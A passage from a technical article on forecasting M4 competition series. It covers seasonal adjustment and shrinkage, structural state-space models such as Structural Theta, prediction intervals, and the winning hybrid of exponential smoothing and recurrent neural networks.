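Whether the trend is damped also depends heavily on the starting values. The share of yearly series without damping was 29 per cent with one set of starting values and 43 per cent with the other, yet the overall sMAPE hardly changed, at 13.5 and 13.8. Short series evidently contain too little information to determine the damping parameter φ precisely, and quite different values of φ can produce about equally accurate forecasts. The M4 winner instead used a neural network to learn the trend from many series at once.

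## How much should estimated seasonal patterns be trusted?

Every observation in a series helps to estimate its slope, but a year of data provides only one observation of each of the twelve values in a monthly seasonal pattern. Many M4 series cover only a few years. The shortest quarterly series cover four years, the shortest monthly ones three and a half, and the shortest weekly ones about a year and a half.

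Ignoring seasonality can make forecasts less accurate. Armstrong (2004), in *Damped Seasonality Factors*, recalls that seasonal adjustment reduced the average percentage error from 23.0 to 17.7 per cent on 68 monthly series from the first M competition. He also notes that seasonal factors sometimes make forecasts worse.

### The adjustment in the M4 benchmarks

M4's statistical benchmarks remove the seasonal pattern, forecast what is left, and put the pattern back. Castle and colleagues set out the calculation, which for quarterly data goes as follows.

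1. Compute the correlations r₁ to r₄ between values one to four quarters apart, and from them R = T·r₄² / (1 + 2(r₁² + r₂² + r₃²)), where T is the number of observations. Treat the series as seasonal only if R exceeds 2.71, the threshold for a 10 per cent significance test.
2. Compute a centred moving average: half the value from two quarters earlier, the three values in the middle, and half the value from two quarters later, all divided by four. Every season has the same weight in it, so a stable pattern cancels out.
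3. Divide each observation by its moving average.
4. Average these ratios separately for each quarter, and rescale the four averages so that their mean is 1. These are the seasonal factors.
5. Divide the series by its factors, forecast the result, and multiply each forecast by the factor for its quarter.

Here is an invented series, with the ratios in brackets:

| Year | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
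| 1 | 90 | 100 | 120 (1.176) | 94 (0.900) |
| 2 | 98 (0.918) | 112 (1.030) | 126 (1.140) | 104 (0.933) |
| 3 | 102 (0.899) | 116 (1.004) | 138 (1.182) | 108 (0.909) |
| 4 | 108 (0.896) | 126 (1.035) | 142 | 114 |
| Factor | 0.903 | 1.021 | 1.164 | 0.912 |

The first ratio is 120/102 = 1.176, where 102 is the moving average (45 + 100 + 120 + 94 + 49)/4. The first two and last two quarters have no ratio because the moving average uses two quarters on each side, so four years of data give only three ratios for each quarter of the year. The last seasonally adjusted value is 114/0.912 = 125.0. Naive2 carries this value forward and multiplies it by each quarter's seasonal factor, which gives forecasts of 112.8, 127.6, 145.5 and 114.0.

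The series passes the test with R = 4.2. On its first three years alone, R is 2.1, and the benchmarks would have treated the series as nonseasonal, although anyone can see the pattern in the table. Even a perfectly regular wave (high, middle, low, middle) gives an R of only 2.2 over three years, so noise is not the main reason. Twelve observations contain only eight pairs of values a year apart, which limits r₄ to two thirds for such a wave, and the strong negative correlation between values half a year apart enlarges the denominator.

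### Why the test finds too much seasonality

On longer series the test errs the other way, detecting seasonality where there is only persistence. Castle and colleagues point out that it assumes little correlation between values less than a year apart, whereas most M4 series change slowly, so each value is close to the one before. For 100 quarterly observations with no seasonal pattern and correlations of 0.97, 0.94, 0.91 and 0.88 at one to four quarters, R is 12.3, far above the threshold.

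Their remedy is to test the changes in the logarithm of the series. If a series is a random walk, its changes are uncorrelated, and the false alarms fall back to about the intended one in ten. The difference is greatest for daily data. When Castle and colleagues tested those series for a five-day pattern, almost all looked seasonal before differencing and almost none afterwards. (The organisers gave daily series no seasonal period, so this particular error did not affect the benchmarks.)

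Their own entry, Card, instead tests the same changes with an analysis of variance, which compares the differences between the seasons' average growth rates with the variation within each season. In the example above, the average log changes are 0.01, 0.14, 0.14 and −0.22, and the test statistic is about 118 against a threshold of 2.9, which is overwhelming evidence of seasonality where the autocorrelation test found only marginal evidence. Card still requires three full years plus one observation before it tests for a pattern, so it too would have treated the first three years as non-seasonal.

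*Card forecasts for M4* (Doornik, Castle and Hendry, 2020) reports that, by this test, roughly half of the quarterly, monthly and weekly series are seasonal, along with 7 per cent of the daily and 96 per cent of the hourly series. Castle and colleagues found that a loose 10 per cent threshold worked best for forecasting. This makes sense if missing a real pattern does more harm than including a spurious one. Missing a strong pattern spoils nearly every forecast, while the factors in a spurious pattern are usually close to 1 and do modest damage.

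### What poor seasonal handling costs

Castle and colleagues' simplified Theta method, THIMA.log, did as well as Card or better on yearly data. The two methods diverge as the seasonal pattern becomes more complicated:

| Data | sMAPE, THIMA.log | sMAPE, Card | MASE, THIMA.log | MASE, Card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly | 10.03 | 10.00 | 1.17 | 1.16 |
| Monthly | 13.21 | 12.78 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
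| Weekly | 7.91 | 6.73 | 2.55 | 2.30 |
| Hourly | 18.41 | 8.91 | 2.50 | 0.80 |

On hourly series, Card's sMAPE is less than half of THIMA.log's. The benchmark adjustment, which THIMA.log used, computes one factor for each hour of the day, so nine o'clock on Sunday gets the same factor as nine o'clock on Monday, even though electricity load and web traffic differ between the two days. The methods also model the level and trend differently, but that is unlikely to explain much of the gap, because Theta, which also used the benchmark adjustment, had an hourly sMAPE within 1 per cent of Naive2's.

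Card gets most of its seasonal detail from calibration, which fits a regression to the series and its first-round forecasts together and uses the fitted values instead. For hourly data the usual regression is

- xₜ = μ + ρxₜ₋₆ + ρ₂₄xₜ₋₂₄ + ρ₂₅xₜ₋₂₅ + ρ₁₆₈xₜ₋₁₆₈ + an effect for each hour of the day + uₜ

where x is the logarithm of the series and uₜ is the error. The term xₜ₋₂₄ is the same hour yesterday and xₜ₋₁₆₈ the same hour a week ago. Suppose ρ₁₆₈ is 0.6 and last Sunday's load at nine was 20 per cent below Monday's. That term alone then makes the Sunday forecast about an eighth lower than the Monday one.

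When Card fits a regression to a series extended with its own first-round forecasts, the real data still mostly determine the coefficients, because an hourly series has at least 700 real observations and only 48 forecasts. The first-round forecasts supply the level and trend, and the regression moves their seasonal shape towards the one in the history. A perfect fit would leave the forecasts unchanged. The forecasts cannot explode, because the regression never extrapolates from its own output, so Card can use more terms than would be safe in an ordinary forecasting model.

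Card calibrates hourly forecasts twice, once for each of its two component methods and again after averaging them. In Castle and colleagues' tests on held-back data, calibration improved forecasts slightly for quarterly and monthly series and a great deal for weekly and hourly ones. It made forecasts less accurate at very short horizons, so their revised version averages the calibrated and uncalibrated forecasts for the first two steps.

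### Shrinking the factors

Even when a seasonal pattern is real, its estimate tends to be too pronounced. Each estimated factor is the true one plus an error, and the errors add to the spread of the factors. In a series with no seasonality, the twelve estimated monthly factors would still differ. Miller and Williams (2004) simulated 90 kinds of monthly series resembling those in M3 and found that X-12-ARIMA, the US Census Bureau's seasonal adjustment program, consistently overestimated the seasonal variation, by about as much as statistical theory predicts. Williams (2007), in *Seasonality Shrinkage Procedures for Small Samples*, therefore advises forecasters with short series to reduce the spread of the factors.

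For a multiplicative pattern, shrinkage replaces each factor f by

- 1 + λ(f − 1)

with λ between 0 (no seasonality) and 1 (the full estimate). With λ = 0.8, the third-quarter factor in the example falls from 1.164 to 1.131, and the fourth-quarter factor rises from 0.912 to 0.930. Naive2's forecast for the next third quarter drops from 145.5 to 138.7. About two fifths of that drop comes from the last observation, a fourth-quarter value, which the method now adjusts upwards by less.

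How large should λ be? Zhang, Chen and colleagues, in *Generalised Estimators for Seasonal Forecasting by Combining Grouping with Shrinkage Approaches*, derive the best value for a series with a constant level and a fixed additive pattern. If S is a season's true effect, σ² the variance of the noise, q the number of seasons and r the number of years, it is

- λ = S² / (S² + (q − 1)σ²/(qr))

The second term in the denominator is the variance of the estimated effect, so this is the same formula as the one for the best fraction of an estimated slope. For quarterly data it gives:

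| Years of data | Effect half the noise | Effect equal to the noise | Effect twice the noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.73 | 0.91 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| 5 | 0.63 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| 10 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

Here "noise" means the standard deviation of the noise, σ. The length of the series is not enough to choose λ. Armstrong reports that Miller and Williams tried damping by the number of years alone and found no improvement, probably because this damped strong patterns too much.

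The formula also implies that shrinkage has a limited effect on accuracy, because most of the forecast error comes from future noise that no seasonal factor can remove. With an effect half the size of the noise, perfect shrinkage reduces the typical error by about 5 per cent given three years of data, and by under 1 per cent given ten. Real gains should be smaller, because the forecaster doesn't know S and has to estimate λ from the same short series.

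Miller and Williams (2003), in *Shrinkage estimators of time series seasonal factors*, tested two methods of shrinking estimated seasonal factors. Both beat the classical factors on monthly series from the first M competition and in simulations, where the margin was sometimes wide. According to Armstrong's summary of their work on real data, shrinkage helped about 60 per cent of the series and reduced errors by about 4 per cent.

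Spiliotis, Assimakopoulos and Nikolopoulos (2019), in *Forecasting with a hybrid method utilizing data smoothing*, applied the same estimators to M3 and found much smaller gains. Errors fell by 0.41 per cent on monthly data, 0.06 per cent on quarterly data and 0.22 per cent overall. Part of the gap arises because these averages include many series without a multiplicative seasonal pattern. Findley, Wills and Monsell (2004), in *Seasonal adjustment perspectives on “Damping seasonal factors”*, count only about 500 of the 1,428 monthly M3 series as having one. If only those series benefited, their errors fell by a little over 1 per cent, which is still well short of 4 per cent and tiny compared with the 23 per cent gained by adjusting for seasonality at all.

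Shrinking a series' seasonal factors toward the pattern of similar series may work better than shrinking them toward no seasonality. Armstrong suggests averaging a brand's factors with those of its product class. Zhang and colleagues compare shrinking one product's pattern with using the average pattern of a group. Under Zhang and colleagues' condition, if m products share the same true pattern and have equally large, unrelated noise, the group average is better whenever λ exceeds 1/m, which is almost always the case with ten such products. Products whose true patterns differ would lose some or all of this advantage. M4 entrants also had no names to go by, so they could not easily tell which series belonged together.

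### Forecasting the seasons separately

Li, Petropoulos and Kang (2021), in *Improving forecasting by subsampling seasonal time series*, combine forecasts from several versions of a series instead of relying on a single estimated seasonal pattern. From a quarterly series, they build four series that each contain only one quarter of the year, four that contain two adjacent quarters, and four that contain three. Software selects and fits a model for each of these twelve series and for the original. To forecast the next first quarter, they average the forecasts from every series that includes first quarters, counting the original four times.

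A series made up only of first quarters has no seasonality to detect. If the software extrapolates it separately from the series of third quarters, the combined forecast will have a seasonal shape even if none of the models contains a seasonal component. Li and colleagues show an M3 series where this happened. Forecasting the quarters separately therefore protects against errors in the seasonality test.

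These are the MASEs on the M1, M3 and M4 series together (the hourly data come only from M4):

| Data | ETS | ETS with subsamples | ARIMA | ARIMA with subsamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly | 1.165 | 1.160 | 1.171 | 1.177 |
| Monthly | 0.947 | 0.914 | 0.931 | 0.911 |
| Hourly | 1.824 | 1.034 | 0.949 | 0.868 |

The 43 per cent improvement for hourly ETS reflects how poorly ETS did on hourly data more than the benefit of subsampling. ARIMA without subsamples was better than ETS with them, and Card, at 0.80, beat both. Li and colleagues found that ETS gained most on hourly series where it had chosen a trend and no seasonal pattern, which is usually a mistake for hourly data.

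For quarterly data, forecasts one quarter ahead got worse, with the MASE for ETS rising from 0.599 to 0.644. This is probably because the latest observation in a series of first quarters is a year old when the next first quarter arrives, so the method ignores more recent information about the level.

### Fixed or evolving patterns

The benchmark seasonal factors give every year equal weight, which is right if the pattern never changes. Holt-Winters smoothing and the basic structural model let the pattern change over time, as does Delta, one of the two methods used in Card. For a series with at least four years of data, Delta estimates each season's effect on growth as an average that gives the latest year a weight of 9/15 and the three years before it weights of 3/15, 2/15 and 1/15.

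Giving recent years more weight tracks a changing seasonal pattern more closely but averages out less noise. If each year's reading is the true seasonal effect plus independent noise, Delta's weights leave 42 per cent of the noise variance in the estimate, about the same as a simple average over 2.4 years. A longer history doesn't help, because Delta gives the earlier years no weight.

Suppose the true effect also takes a random step each year. One can then work out how large the steps must be, relative to the noise, before Delta's weights predict next year's effect better than the plain average:

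| Years of data | Smallest yearly step, as a share of the noise |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.51 |
| 10 | 0.35 |
| 20 | 0.25 |

With four years of data, the pattern would have to be very unstable, shifting each year by half the size of the noise, to justify an evolving estimate. Four years also contain only three year-to-year changes for each season, which is too few to tell whether the pattern shifts that much. A fixed pattern, shrunk if it is weak, is the sensible default for series of three to five years. With ten years or more, it becomes realistic to estimate how fast the pattern changes. In a structural model, this means estimating the variance of the seasonal disturbance, where zero gives a fixed pattern. A strong outside reason to expect change, such as a new holiday or a shift to online sales, can justify an evolving pattern with fewer years of data.

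*Pure Shrinkage Estimator for Exponential Smoothing Models* proposes shrinking the smoothing weights so that new observations change the components less. The more the seasonal weight is shrunk, the closer an evolving seasonal pattern comes to a fixed one.

### Imposed or discovered patterns

In *Probabilistic Seasonality*, Saad and Walker (2026) compare X-13ARIMA-SEATS, the successor to X-12-ARIMA, which imposes a seasonal structure, with Seasonal AutoGP, which infers one from the data. Seasonal AutoGP builds many candidate models by adding and multiplying constant, linear, smooth and periodic parts, though some candidates may have no periodic part. It weights the candidates by how well they explain the data and produces a range of plausible seasonal patterns with their probabilities.

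The simulations imitate a series of monthly airline passenger numbers from 1949 to 1960. X-13's default model comes from the same series, so the test favours X-13. When the seasonal signal was weak, neither method recovered the pattern consistently better. At intermediate strength, imposing a structure was more accurate than discovering one from the data. In the longest samples, discovery was more accurate at ten of the twelve forecast horizons. This agrees with the arithmetic above, which showed that assumptions about the pattern are most useful when the data contain some evidence of it but not much.

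Seasonal AutoGP had smaller twelve-month forecast errors than X-13 on six of eight monthly US economic series. Its errors were 33 per cent smaller for core consumer prices and 24 per cent smaller for retail sales. Better seasonal estimates may account for only part of this improvement, since the two methods also model the trend differently.

Saad and Walker also tracked the seasonal estimates for the month in which Covid-19 hit each series. X-13 later revised them by several times the usual amount, and its revisions to payroll employment and housing starts peaked 37 months later. Seasonal AutoGP made most of its changes within two to five months. The method's measure of how much the current estimate might still change was unusually high for four of the eight series in the month of the shock, and for all eight three months later.

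## How did state-space and structural models perform on the M4 series?

M4's organisers ran the two standard automatic methods, ETS and ARIMA, on all 100,000 series. For each series, the ETS software selects an exponential smoothing model, and the ARIMA software selects how many past values and past errors to use. The organisers' online archive, Mcompetitions' *M4-methods*, includes these forecasts and those of the entries and benchmarks.

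The scores below come from the organisers' full results, except for the last three methods' yearly figures, which come from the rerun in *The R codes*.

| Method | sMAPE | MASE | OWA | sMAPE, yearly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETS | 12.7 | 1.68 | 0.908 | 15.4 |
| ARIMA | 12.7 | 1.67 | 0.903 | 15.2 |
| Damped trend | 12.7 | 1.68 | 0.907 | 15.2 |
| Comb | 12.6 | 1.66 | 0.898 | 14.9 |
| Theta | 12.3 | 1.70 | 0.897 | 14.6 |

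ETS and ARIMA beat Naive2 by nine or ten per cent but finished slightly behind Comb and Theta. Automatic ETS can include a damped trend for any series, yet it did no better than the benchmark that always uses one. The two methods handle seasonality differently, so the overall comparison doesn't isolate the effect of always damping the trend. On yearly series, where seasonality plays no part, always damping was slightly more accurate than automatic selection.

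These results are weak evidence against state-space models in general, because the damped trend and Theta methods have state-space forms too. They suggest that choosing one model per series from its fit to a short history improves accuracy very little. They don't test structural models, since ETS has a single source of error and ARIMA has no separate components.

### Why M4 did not test structural models

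Structural models had a short but respectable forecasting record before M4. Andrews (1994), in *Forecasting Performance of Structural Time Series Models*, compared them with four methods of similar complexity on 111 business and economic series from the first M competition. The structural models did well on annual, quarterly and monthly data, especially at long horizons and on seasonal series. Andrews counts them among the most accurate of the more complex methods, though complex methods were not necessarily more accurate than simple ones in that competition.

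Most later comparisons left them out. Villegas and Pedregal, in *Automatic selection of Unobserved Components models for supply chain forecasting*, a preprint of January 2017 from the University of Castilla-La Mancha in Spain, give four reasons:

- Academics developed the models without trying to spread them among businesses.
- Many forecasters believed, without having tested it, that the models add nothing to exponential smoothing.
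- Analysts usually specified each model by hand, which is impossible for thousands of series.
- Software was scarce.

Villegas and Pedregal had built a tool suitable for M4 a year before the competition began. It chose structural models automatically, and they tested it on 517 days of sales of 166 products from a Spanish food chain. They report that the structural models compared very favourably with ETS and ARIMA.

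Pedregal and colleagues came tenth in M4 with an OWA of 0.869, but their entry made almost no use of structural models. For yearly and quarterly data, they used a version of Theta and fitted an ARMA model (ARIMA without differencing) to its errors. For monthly, weekly and daily data, they averaged the best of the organisers' benchmarks. They used a separate seasonal model only for the 414 hourly series, so structural models can have produced at most about 1.6 per cent of their forecasts.

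Petropoulos and Makridakis summarise ten of the best entries, and none of the summaries mentions a structural model. The closest is TBATS, one of three methods that David Shaub averaged for the yearly data, but it has a single source of error. Some entrants never shared their code, so a lower-ranked entry may have used a structural model without anyone drawing attention to it.

Software is no longer much of an obstacle. Pedregal describes his UComp library, published in 2022, as the first to search structural models exhaustively and automatically. It works in four stages:

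1. Regress the series on a cubic trend and the seasonal sine and cosine waves. Drop any wave whose t-statistics are below 1.645, keep any with one above 3, and leave the rest undecided.
2. Fit 23 combinations of trend, seasonal and irregular components, or 47 if the series may have a cycle, and keep the one with the best information criterion.
3. If the forecast errors of the chosen model are still correlated, fit an ARMA model to them.
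4. Estimate the components and the ARMA part together, and keep the enlarged model only if its criterion is better.

Running this search on the M4 series would test structural models properly, though the result for automatic ETS suggests that a wider search may not improve forecasts. The tests that followed M4 instead applied each of a few small models to every series. Giacomo Sbrana of NEOMA Business School and Andrea Silvestrini of the Bank of Italy carried out three of these tests.

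### A trend that can stop at any time

Their first model was McKenzie and Gardner's random-coefficient trend, in which the current slope survives each period with probability φ. In full, it reads

- observation: yₜ = ℓₜ₋₁ + Aₜbₜ₋₁ + vₜ
- level: ℓₜ = ℓₜ₋₁ + Aₜbₜ₋₁ + αvₜ
- slope: bₜ = Aₜbₜ₋₁ + βvₜ

where Aₜ is 1 if the slope survives and 0 if it does not. In periods when Aₜ is 1, the level and slope follow Holt's method. When it is 0, the level follows simple smoothing and the old slope disappears. One shock, vₜ, drives everything, so this is a state-space model but not a structural one.

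The model is hard to estimate because Aₜ, which turns the trend on or off, is not observed. A yearly series of 28 observations has 27 transitions, each with the trend on or off, which makes about 134 million possible histories. Sbrana and Silvestrini (2022), in *Random coefficient state-space model*, avoid this problem by using the link between the Kalman filter and the model's autocovariances, which measure how strongly values a given number of periods apart move together.

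In the local level model, a correlation of −0.4 between successive changes in the series implies a steady-state gain, or smoothing weight, of 0.5. A forecaster can therefore calculate the weight from that one correlation, without running the filter for many trial values.

The random-coefficient model assumes that trends end at random. On the yearly M3 data, it beat every benchmark that was not a combination of methods. On the yearly M4 data, Sbrana and Silvestrini found that its point forecasts were about as accurate as those of Theta, which halves the slope of the trend.

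### A random walk with drift and a temporary deviation

Sbrana and Silvestrini (2023), in *The RWDAR model*, next tried a model with two components:

- observation: yₜ = ℓₜ + aₜ
- level: ℓₜ₊₁ = ℓₜ + c + ηₜ
- temporary deviation: aₜ₊₁ = ρaₜ + εₜ

The level grows by a constant drift c each period, and shocks to it are permanent. The deviation aₜ fades because only a fraction ρ of it carries over to the next period. A country's output might follow such a model if new technology raised it permanently while recessions lowered it for a few years. When ρ is zero, the deviation is noise that lasts one period, and the model becomes a local level with drift.

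The steady Kalman gain in this model solves the algebraic Riccati equation, which expresses the condition that an update leaves the variances unchanged. If q is the variance of ηₜ divided by that of εₜ, the formula in *The R codes* for the share of a forecast error that goes to the level is

- K = 2√q / (√q(1 − ρ) + √(4 + q(1 + ρ)²))

and the rest, 1 − K, goes to the temporary deviation. With q = 0.5 and ρ = 0.8, K is 0.56. If an observation is 10 above its forecast, the level rises by 5.6 and the deviation by 4.4. The next forecast rises by 5.6 + 0.8 × 4.4 = 9.1, but the forecast six periods ahead rises by only 6.8. With ρ = 0 the formula gives K = 0.5, as in the local level example, and the same surprise raises the forecasts at every horizon by 5.

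Using the settled gain from the start also simplifies estimation. The forecast errors then have the same variance in every period, so maximum likelihood means minimising the sum of squared errors. The software minimises this sum over three numbers, q, ρ and c. In simulations, Sbrana and Silvestrini found that this shortcut performed as well as the standard filter.

On the yearly M4 series the model had an sMAPE of 13.69 and a MASE of 3.06, well ahead of classic Theta.

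### Structural Theta

*The structural Theta method and its predictive performance in the M4-Competition* (Sbrana and Silvestrini, 2025) presents the third model, a simpler one that rewrites Theta with more than one source of error. In the paper's code, this is the local level model with drift, which is RWDAR with ρ set to zero.

The code searches over only two parameters, the drift c and the variance ratio q. For each trial pair, it runs the full Kalman filter and computes the likelihood. The filter takes the first observation as its initial estimate and gives that estimate a very large variance, so that the second observation can correct it strongly.

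This start matters for short series. Suppose q is 0.01, which implies a steady gain of about 0.10. If simple smoothing sets its first level to the first observation and uses that gain throughout, the first of thirteen observations still has 30 per cent of the weight in the final level. In the Kalman filter, the gain begins at about 0.5 and falls gradually, so the first observation ends up with 6 per cent. Software can also avoid the problem by estimating the starting level, which adds one parameter.

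The structural version of Theta uses the full estimated drift, whereas classic Theta halves the regression slope. For the five observations used earlier to illustrate Theta (100, 104, 105, 108 and 118), with q fixed at 0.5, the most likely drift is 4.1 per period, close to the regression slope of 4. The structural version's next two forecasts are 119.8 and 123.8, compared with 115.75 and 117.75 from classic Theta.

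The next table compares the yearly results with those of other methods. The scores for ETS, ARIMA and the two M4 entries come from the organisers, the score for THIMA.log comes from Castle and colleagues, and the rest come from *The R codes*.

| Method | sMAPE | MASE |
|---|---|---|
| Smyl, M4 winner | 13.18 | 2.98 |
| Legaki and Koutsouri, eighth in M4 | 13.37 | 3.01 |
| Structural Theta | 13.51 | 3.05 |
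| THIMA.log | 13.55 | 3.05 |
| RWDAR | 13.69 | 3.06 |
| Classic Theta | 14.60 | 3.38 |
| ARIMA | 15.2 | 3.40 |
| ETS | 15.4 | 3.44 |

Structural Theta's sMAPE was 7.5 per cent lower than classic Theta's, and its MASE was almost 10 per cent lower. The competition winner's errors were about 2.4 per cent lower than Structural Theta's. This is a very good result for a model with two parameters set by search and fitted to one series at a time.

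THIMA.log halves the trend and structural Theta extends it in full, yet they are almost equally accurate, probably because THIMA.log usually works in logarithms and structural Theta in the original units. In the earlier example of a series that grows by 5 per cent a year for 27 years, THIMA.log forecasts a rise of 9.2. Structural Theta's drift would roughly match the average past rise, which is 10.1. Both figures are about half of the 18.7 rise that would occur if growth continued. Classic Theta, which halves the slope in the original units, forecasts only about a quarter of that rise.

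RWDAR was slightly less accurate than structural Theta, although it can represent a wider range of series. The extra component evidently did not improve accuracy on the yearly data, where many series are too short to distinguish a fading deviation from a permanent change. The software for the two models also differs, so the small gap in accuracy may have other causes.

Sbrana and Silvestrini report that structural Theta beat all its variants and competitors on the full M4 dataset. Their code compares it with the naive and smoothing benchmarks, Comb, three other versions of Theta, and RWDAR, but with none of the leading M4 entries. Legaki and Koutsouri's competition entry, which applied another version of Theta to transformed data, was more accurate than structural Theta on the yearly series.

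### What explains the improvement?

The second source of error is unlikely to explain the difference in accuracy. Once its gain has settled, a local level model gives the same forecasts as simple exponential smoothing, so smoothing with the same drift and an equivalent starting value should do about as well. Classic and structural Theta differ mainly in how the software estimates the drift. The result supports estimating the drift from the data instead of fixing it at half the regression slope, as does DOTM's sMAPE of 13.68.

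The code also takes the absolute value of the drift parameter, so the drift cannot be negative. A series that has fallen by 3 a year therefore gets a flat or nearly flat forecast, whereas an unrestricted model would place it 18 lower after six years. A series that has risen by 3 a year still gets the full increase of 18. This restriction is reasonable because most yearly economic and demographic series grow in the long run, and it also helps that sMAPE penalizes high forecasts slightly less than low ones. But it relies on knowledge about the kind of data in M4, which classic Theta did not use.

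Two experiments would show how much the restriction contributes. One would add it to classic Theta, and the other would run structural Theta on series in reverse order, so that growth becomes decline. The published simulations cannot show this because they include only rising trends. In one of them, Sbrana and Silvestrini generated 10,000 series of 60 observations each that fluctuate around a rising straight line. *The R codes* reports that structural Theta's scaled error over six periods was 3.7 per cent below that of ETS and 2.6 per cent below that of ARIMA.

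A smaller concern is that the search begins with a drift of 1 for every M4 series, whether the values are in the tens or the tens of thousands. If the search stops early on some series, the estimated drift will depend partly on the units of measurement.

All three models appeared after the M4 outcomes became public in July 2018. Researchers have little room to tune a model with two parameters that the software estimates from the training data alone, but known outcomes can still affect which model they choose. Those who try several models on the same outcomes will tend to publish the ones that did well, and later papers start from what worked in earlier ones. Petropoulos and Makridakis describe a cruder form of this problem with M3, where some researchers picked settings to get the accuracy they wanted on outcomes they already knew.

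The differences at the top of the table are also too small to rank the methods. On the yearly M3 data, Castle and colleagues found that Theta with their rule for logarithms had an sMAPE 0.6 per cent lower than THIMA.log's. When they dropped the last observation of each series and forecast again, THIMA.log was 1.9 per cent better. The gap between structural Theta and THIMA.log on M4 is 0.3 per cent, from a single forecast date. The 7.5 per cent gap between structural and classic Theta is much harder to dismiss as chance.

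For quarterly, monthly and other seasonal data, the code applies the same kind of fixed multiplicative seasonal adjustment as the M4 benchmarks, then runs the Kalman filter on the adjusted series. Unlike the benchmarks, it adjusts every such series without first testing for seasonality. Because the seasonal factors are estimated outside the state-space model, the filter cannot revise them, and its estimate of the level doesn't account for their uncertainty. The same is true of RWDAR. Neither model is a test of the basic structural model, in which the level, slope and seasonal pattern all evolve, so good scores for them are not evidence that an evolving seasonal component forecasts well.

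### Prediction intervals

A state-space model produces a prediction interval with each forecast, but in M4 such intervals were often too narrow. On the yearly series, average coverage was 0.80 against a target of 0.95, so outcomes fell outside the intervals four times as often as they should have. The organisers' archive has intervals from 20 of the 49 entries. The two most accurate entries came close to the target across all the series, with coverage of 0.948 for Smyl and 0.960 for Montero-Manso and colleagues.

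Prediction intervals can be too narrow partly because standard formulas treat estimated parameters as known. In a random walk with drift, where each yearly change varies around the drift with variance σ², the variance of the outcome six years ahead is 6σ². A yearly series of thirteen observations has only twelve changes, so the estimated drift has variance σ²/12. Over six years the error in the drift is multiplied by six, which adds 36σ²/12 = 3σ² to the variance of the forecast error. The total is 9σ², so a 95 per cent interval based on 6σ² contains the outcome 89 per cent of the time. The forecaster must also estimate σ from the same twelve changes, which lowers coverage to about 86 per cent. With 28 observations, coverage is about 91 per cent.

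The loss is smaller at shorter horizons, so estimation error explains only part of the fall to 80 per cent. The software's choice of a single model and the chance that a trend will end account for more of it.

Statisticians have known about the estimation problem for decades. *Forecasting mean squared error for Structural Time Series Models* (1992) compared error estimates for structural models with and without terms for parameter uncertainty, using simulated small samples. In *Prediction Intervals for ARIMA Models* (1997), Snyder, Ord and Koehler looked for intervals that allow for sampling error.

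Structural Theta's interval formula leaves out uncertainty in the estimated drift. In the simulation code, the forecast variance is the sum of the current level's variance, the observation noise variance, and one level disturbance variance for each further step. If the estimated variance of the level disturbance is zero, which can easily happen on a short series, the interval has the same width at every horizon. In the simulation described above, the 95 per cent intervals nevertheless scored 6 per cent better than those of ETS and 2.5 per cent better than those of ARIMA. The M4 code returns only point forecasts, so it can't be used to make the same comparison on real data.

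Real series also produce large errors more often than a normal distribution predicts. Castle and colleagues collected 630,515 errors from models fitted to the yearly M4 series and found that a normal distribution matched them well only within two standard errors of zero. This fits their view that economic series go through occasional breaks.

After the competition, they rebuilt the intervals for Card, which had come third in that part of M4. For a forecast ẑ of the logarithm of the series, the new bounds are

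- exp(ẑ ± c × (s + π/T))

where s is the standard error, including parameter uncertainty, and T is the number of observations. The multiplier c comes from Student's t distribution, which has fatter tails than the normal. The term π/T widens the interval further, most of all for short series. Castle and colleagues chose π for each frequency by holding back the end of the training data and looking for good coverage and a low interval score. The overall MSIS fell from 15.18 to 13.31, or by 12 per cent, with almost no change in the point forecasts.

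FFORMA, the runner-up in M4, went further in the same direction by learning weights for interval forecasts as well as point forecasts, as described in *M4 methodology*, the team's account of its entry. Errors on held-back data from many series therefore help set the width of the interval, instead of any one model's formula.

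## Do neural networks forecast better with explicit components?

The entry that won M4, described in *A hybrid method of exponential smoothing and recurrent neural networks* (Smyl, 2020), combined a neural network with two components, a level and a seasonal pattern. A neural network is a chain of weighted sums and simple non-linear functions, and training adjusts the weights to reduce the errors in its output. Smyl computed the two components for each series by exponential smoothing and trained the network on many series at once to forecast the growth. In 2019 other researchers beat the winning score with a network that had neither component.

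### The winning method, step by step

Smyl started from Holt-Winters smoothing with a multiplicative seasonal pattern and dropped the slope. For monthly data that leaves

- level: ℓₜ = αyₜ/sₜ + (1 − α)ℓₜ₋₁
- seasonal: sₜ₊₁₂ = βyₜ/ℓₜ + (1 − β)sₜ

where sₜ is the month's seasonal factor, last updated a year earlier. Yearly series have only a level, and hourly series have a second seasonal pattern for the week. A forecast takes five steps:

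1. Run the two equations through the series to get a level and a seasonal factor for every month.
2. Take the most recent values, covering at least a year. Divide each by the latest level and by its own month's factor, then take logarithms.
3. Feed these numbers into the network, along with the series' category, such as finance or macro. The network returns 18 numbers, n₁ to n₁₈, one for each month of the horizon.
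4. Reverse the scaling. The forecast h months ahead is exp(nₕ) × ℓₜ × sₜ₊ₕ.
5. Repeat the whole procedure with other networks and average the forecasts.

Suppose a shop's level was 200 in November, December's seasonal factor is 1.20, α is 0.3 and β is 0.2. December sales are 252. Dividing by 1.20 gives 210, so the new level is 0.3 × 210 + 0.7 × 200 = 203. The factor for next December becomes 0.2 × 252/203 + 0.8 × 1.20 = 1.208. The network receives log(252/(203 × 1.20)) = 0.034, so December sales were about 3.4 per cent above what the level and the seasonal factor imply.

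If the network returns 0.010 for January, whose factor is 0.90, the forecast is 1.010 × 203 × 0.90 = 184.5. If it returns 0.080 for next December, the forecast is 1.083 × 203 × 1.208 = 265.7. If it returned zero for both months, the forecasts would be 182.7 and 245.3, the same as those from simple exponential smoothing with a seasonal pattern. The network therefore supplies the trend, which need not be a straight line. It can flatten as the horizon grows, like a damped trend, without anyone choosing a damping factor.

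The network is recurrent, which means it carries a set of numbers, called its state, from one month to the next as a memory. The monthly version has four layers, which draw on their states from 1, 3, 6 and 12 months earlier, respectively. All the series it trains on share the same network weights, but each has its own level, seasonal factors and state.

For monthly and quarterly data, Smyl split the set of series in half and trained a network on each half. He averaged the forecasts from the last four or five passes through the data, then averaged those results over six to nine complete runs. Each published forecast is therefore an average of roughly 24 to 45 others. For the other frequencies, he trained several networks side by side and assigned each series to the networks that had best forecast its past values.

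### Fitting the components and the network together

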